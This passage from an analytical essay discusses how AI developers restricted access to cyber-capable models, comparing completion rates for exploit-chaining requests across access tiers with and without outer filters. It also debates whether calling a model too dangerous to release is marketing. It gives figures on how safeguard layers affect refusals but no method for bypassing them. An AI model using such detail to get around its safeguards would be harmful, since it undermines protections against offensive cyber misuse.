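OpenAI's percentages show how often a model completes advanced requests, such as linking several exploits together, and don't cover ordinary code review. Even so, the small difference between 1.5% and 2.0% is surprising, because Daybreak Blue members had already passed OpenAI's checks. Removing the outer filters made hardly any difference, presumably because the model's trained refusals remained. A vetted defender's experience depended mainly on the tier OpenAI had assigned them, since for Daybreak Red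 members GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% of such requests and the earlier GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3%.

The companies could learn more from their next releases with little downside. Giving all 150 new partners access at once would have taken Anthropic a good deal of work, so it could have chosen 75 at random to start in June and had the rest start in August. If the first group had repaired many more serious flaws than the second by August, that would have been good evidence that early access helps. Some organisations would have waited two months for a model they needed, but many were waiting anyway.

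### Is "too dangerous to release" marketing?

The suspicion that surrounded GPT-2 returned with Mythos Preview. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had at first deemed the model too dangerous to release. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, security expert Bruce Schneier called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. He was also troubled that almost none of the reported flaws had patches and that Anthropic asked people to trust figures it wouldn't document.

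Schneier may be right about finding flaws, but outside tests gave better evidence of a leap in exploiting them. The danger was therefore real, even if Anthropic exaggerated part of it. Maintainers said they lacked the time to repair the flaws, so slow patching is poor evidence that the flaws were unimportant.

A warning that a model is too powerful for the public can be true and still be good advertising, because it makes the model sound worth paying for. Glasswing also gave some of the world's most important software companies access to Anthropic's newest model. Anthropic priced Mythos Preview at more than twice what it later charged for Fable 5. Anthropic may also have been short of computing power, in which case it gave up less by limiting access than a company with idle computers would have. When it launched Fable 5, it planned to remove the model from subscription plans after two weeks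 and restore it once it had enough capacity.

Anthropic's defenders can cite the sales it lost by keeping its best model from most customers for nine weeks as evidence of its sincerity. That argument is weaker for the November pause. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. The rise doesn't show why Amodei made the decision, and investors may have been reacting to something else. But holding back is weak evidence of sincerity if investors reward a company for it.

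Outside tests are better evidence of how dangerous a model is than its developer's motives are. OpenAI's critics could eventually download the full GPT-2 model and test its dangers themselves. Hardly anyone can do that with Mythos 5 or an unfiltered Astra, so the public has to rely on the few testers, such as AISI, to which the companies give access.
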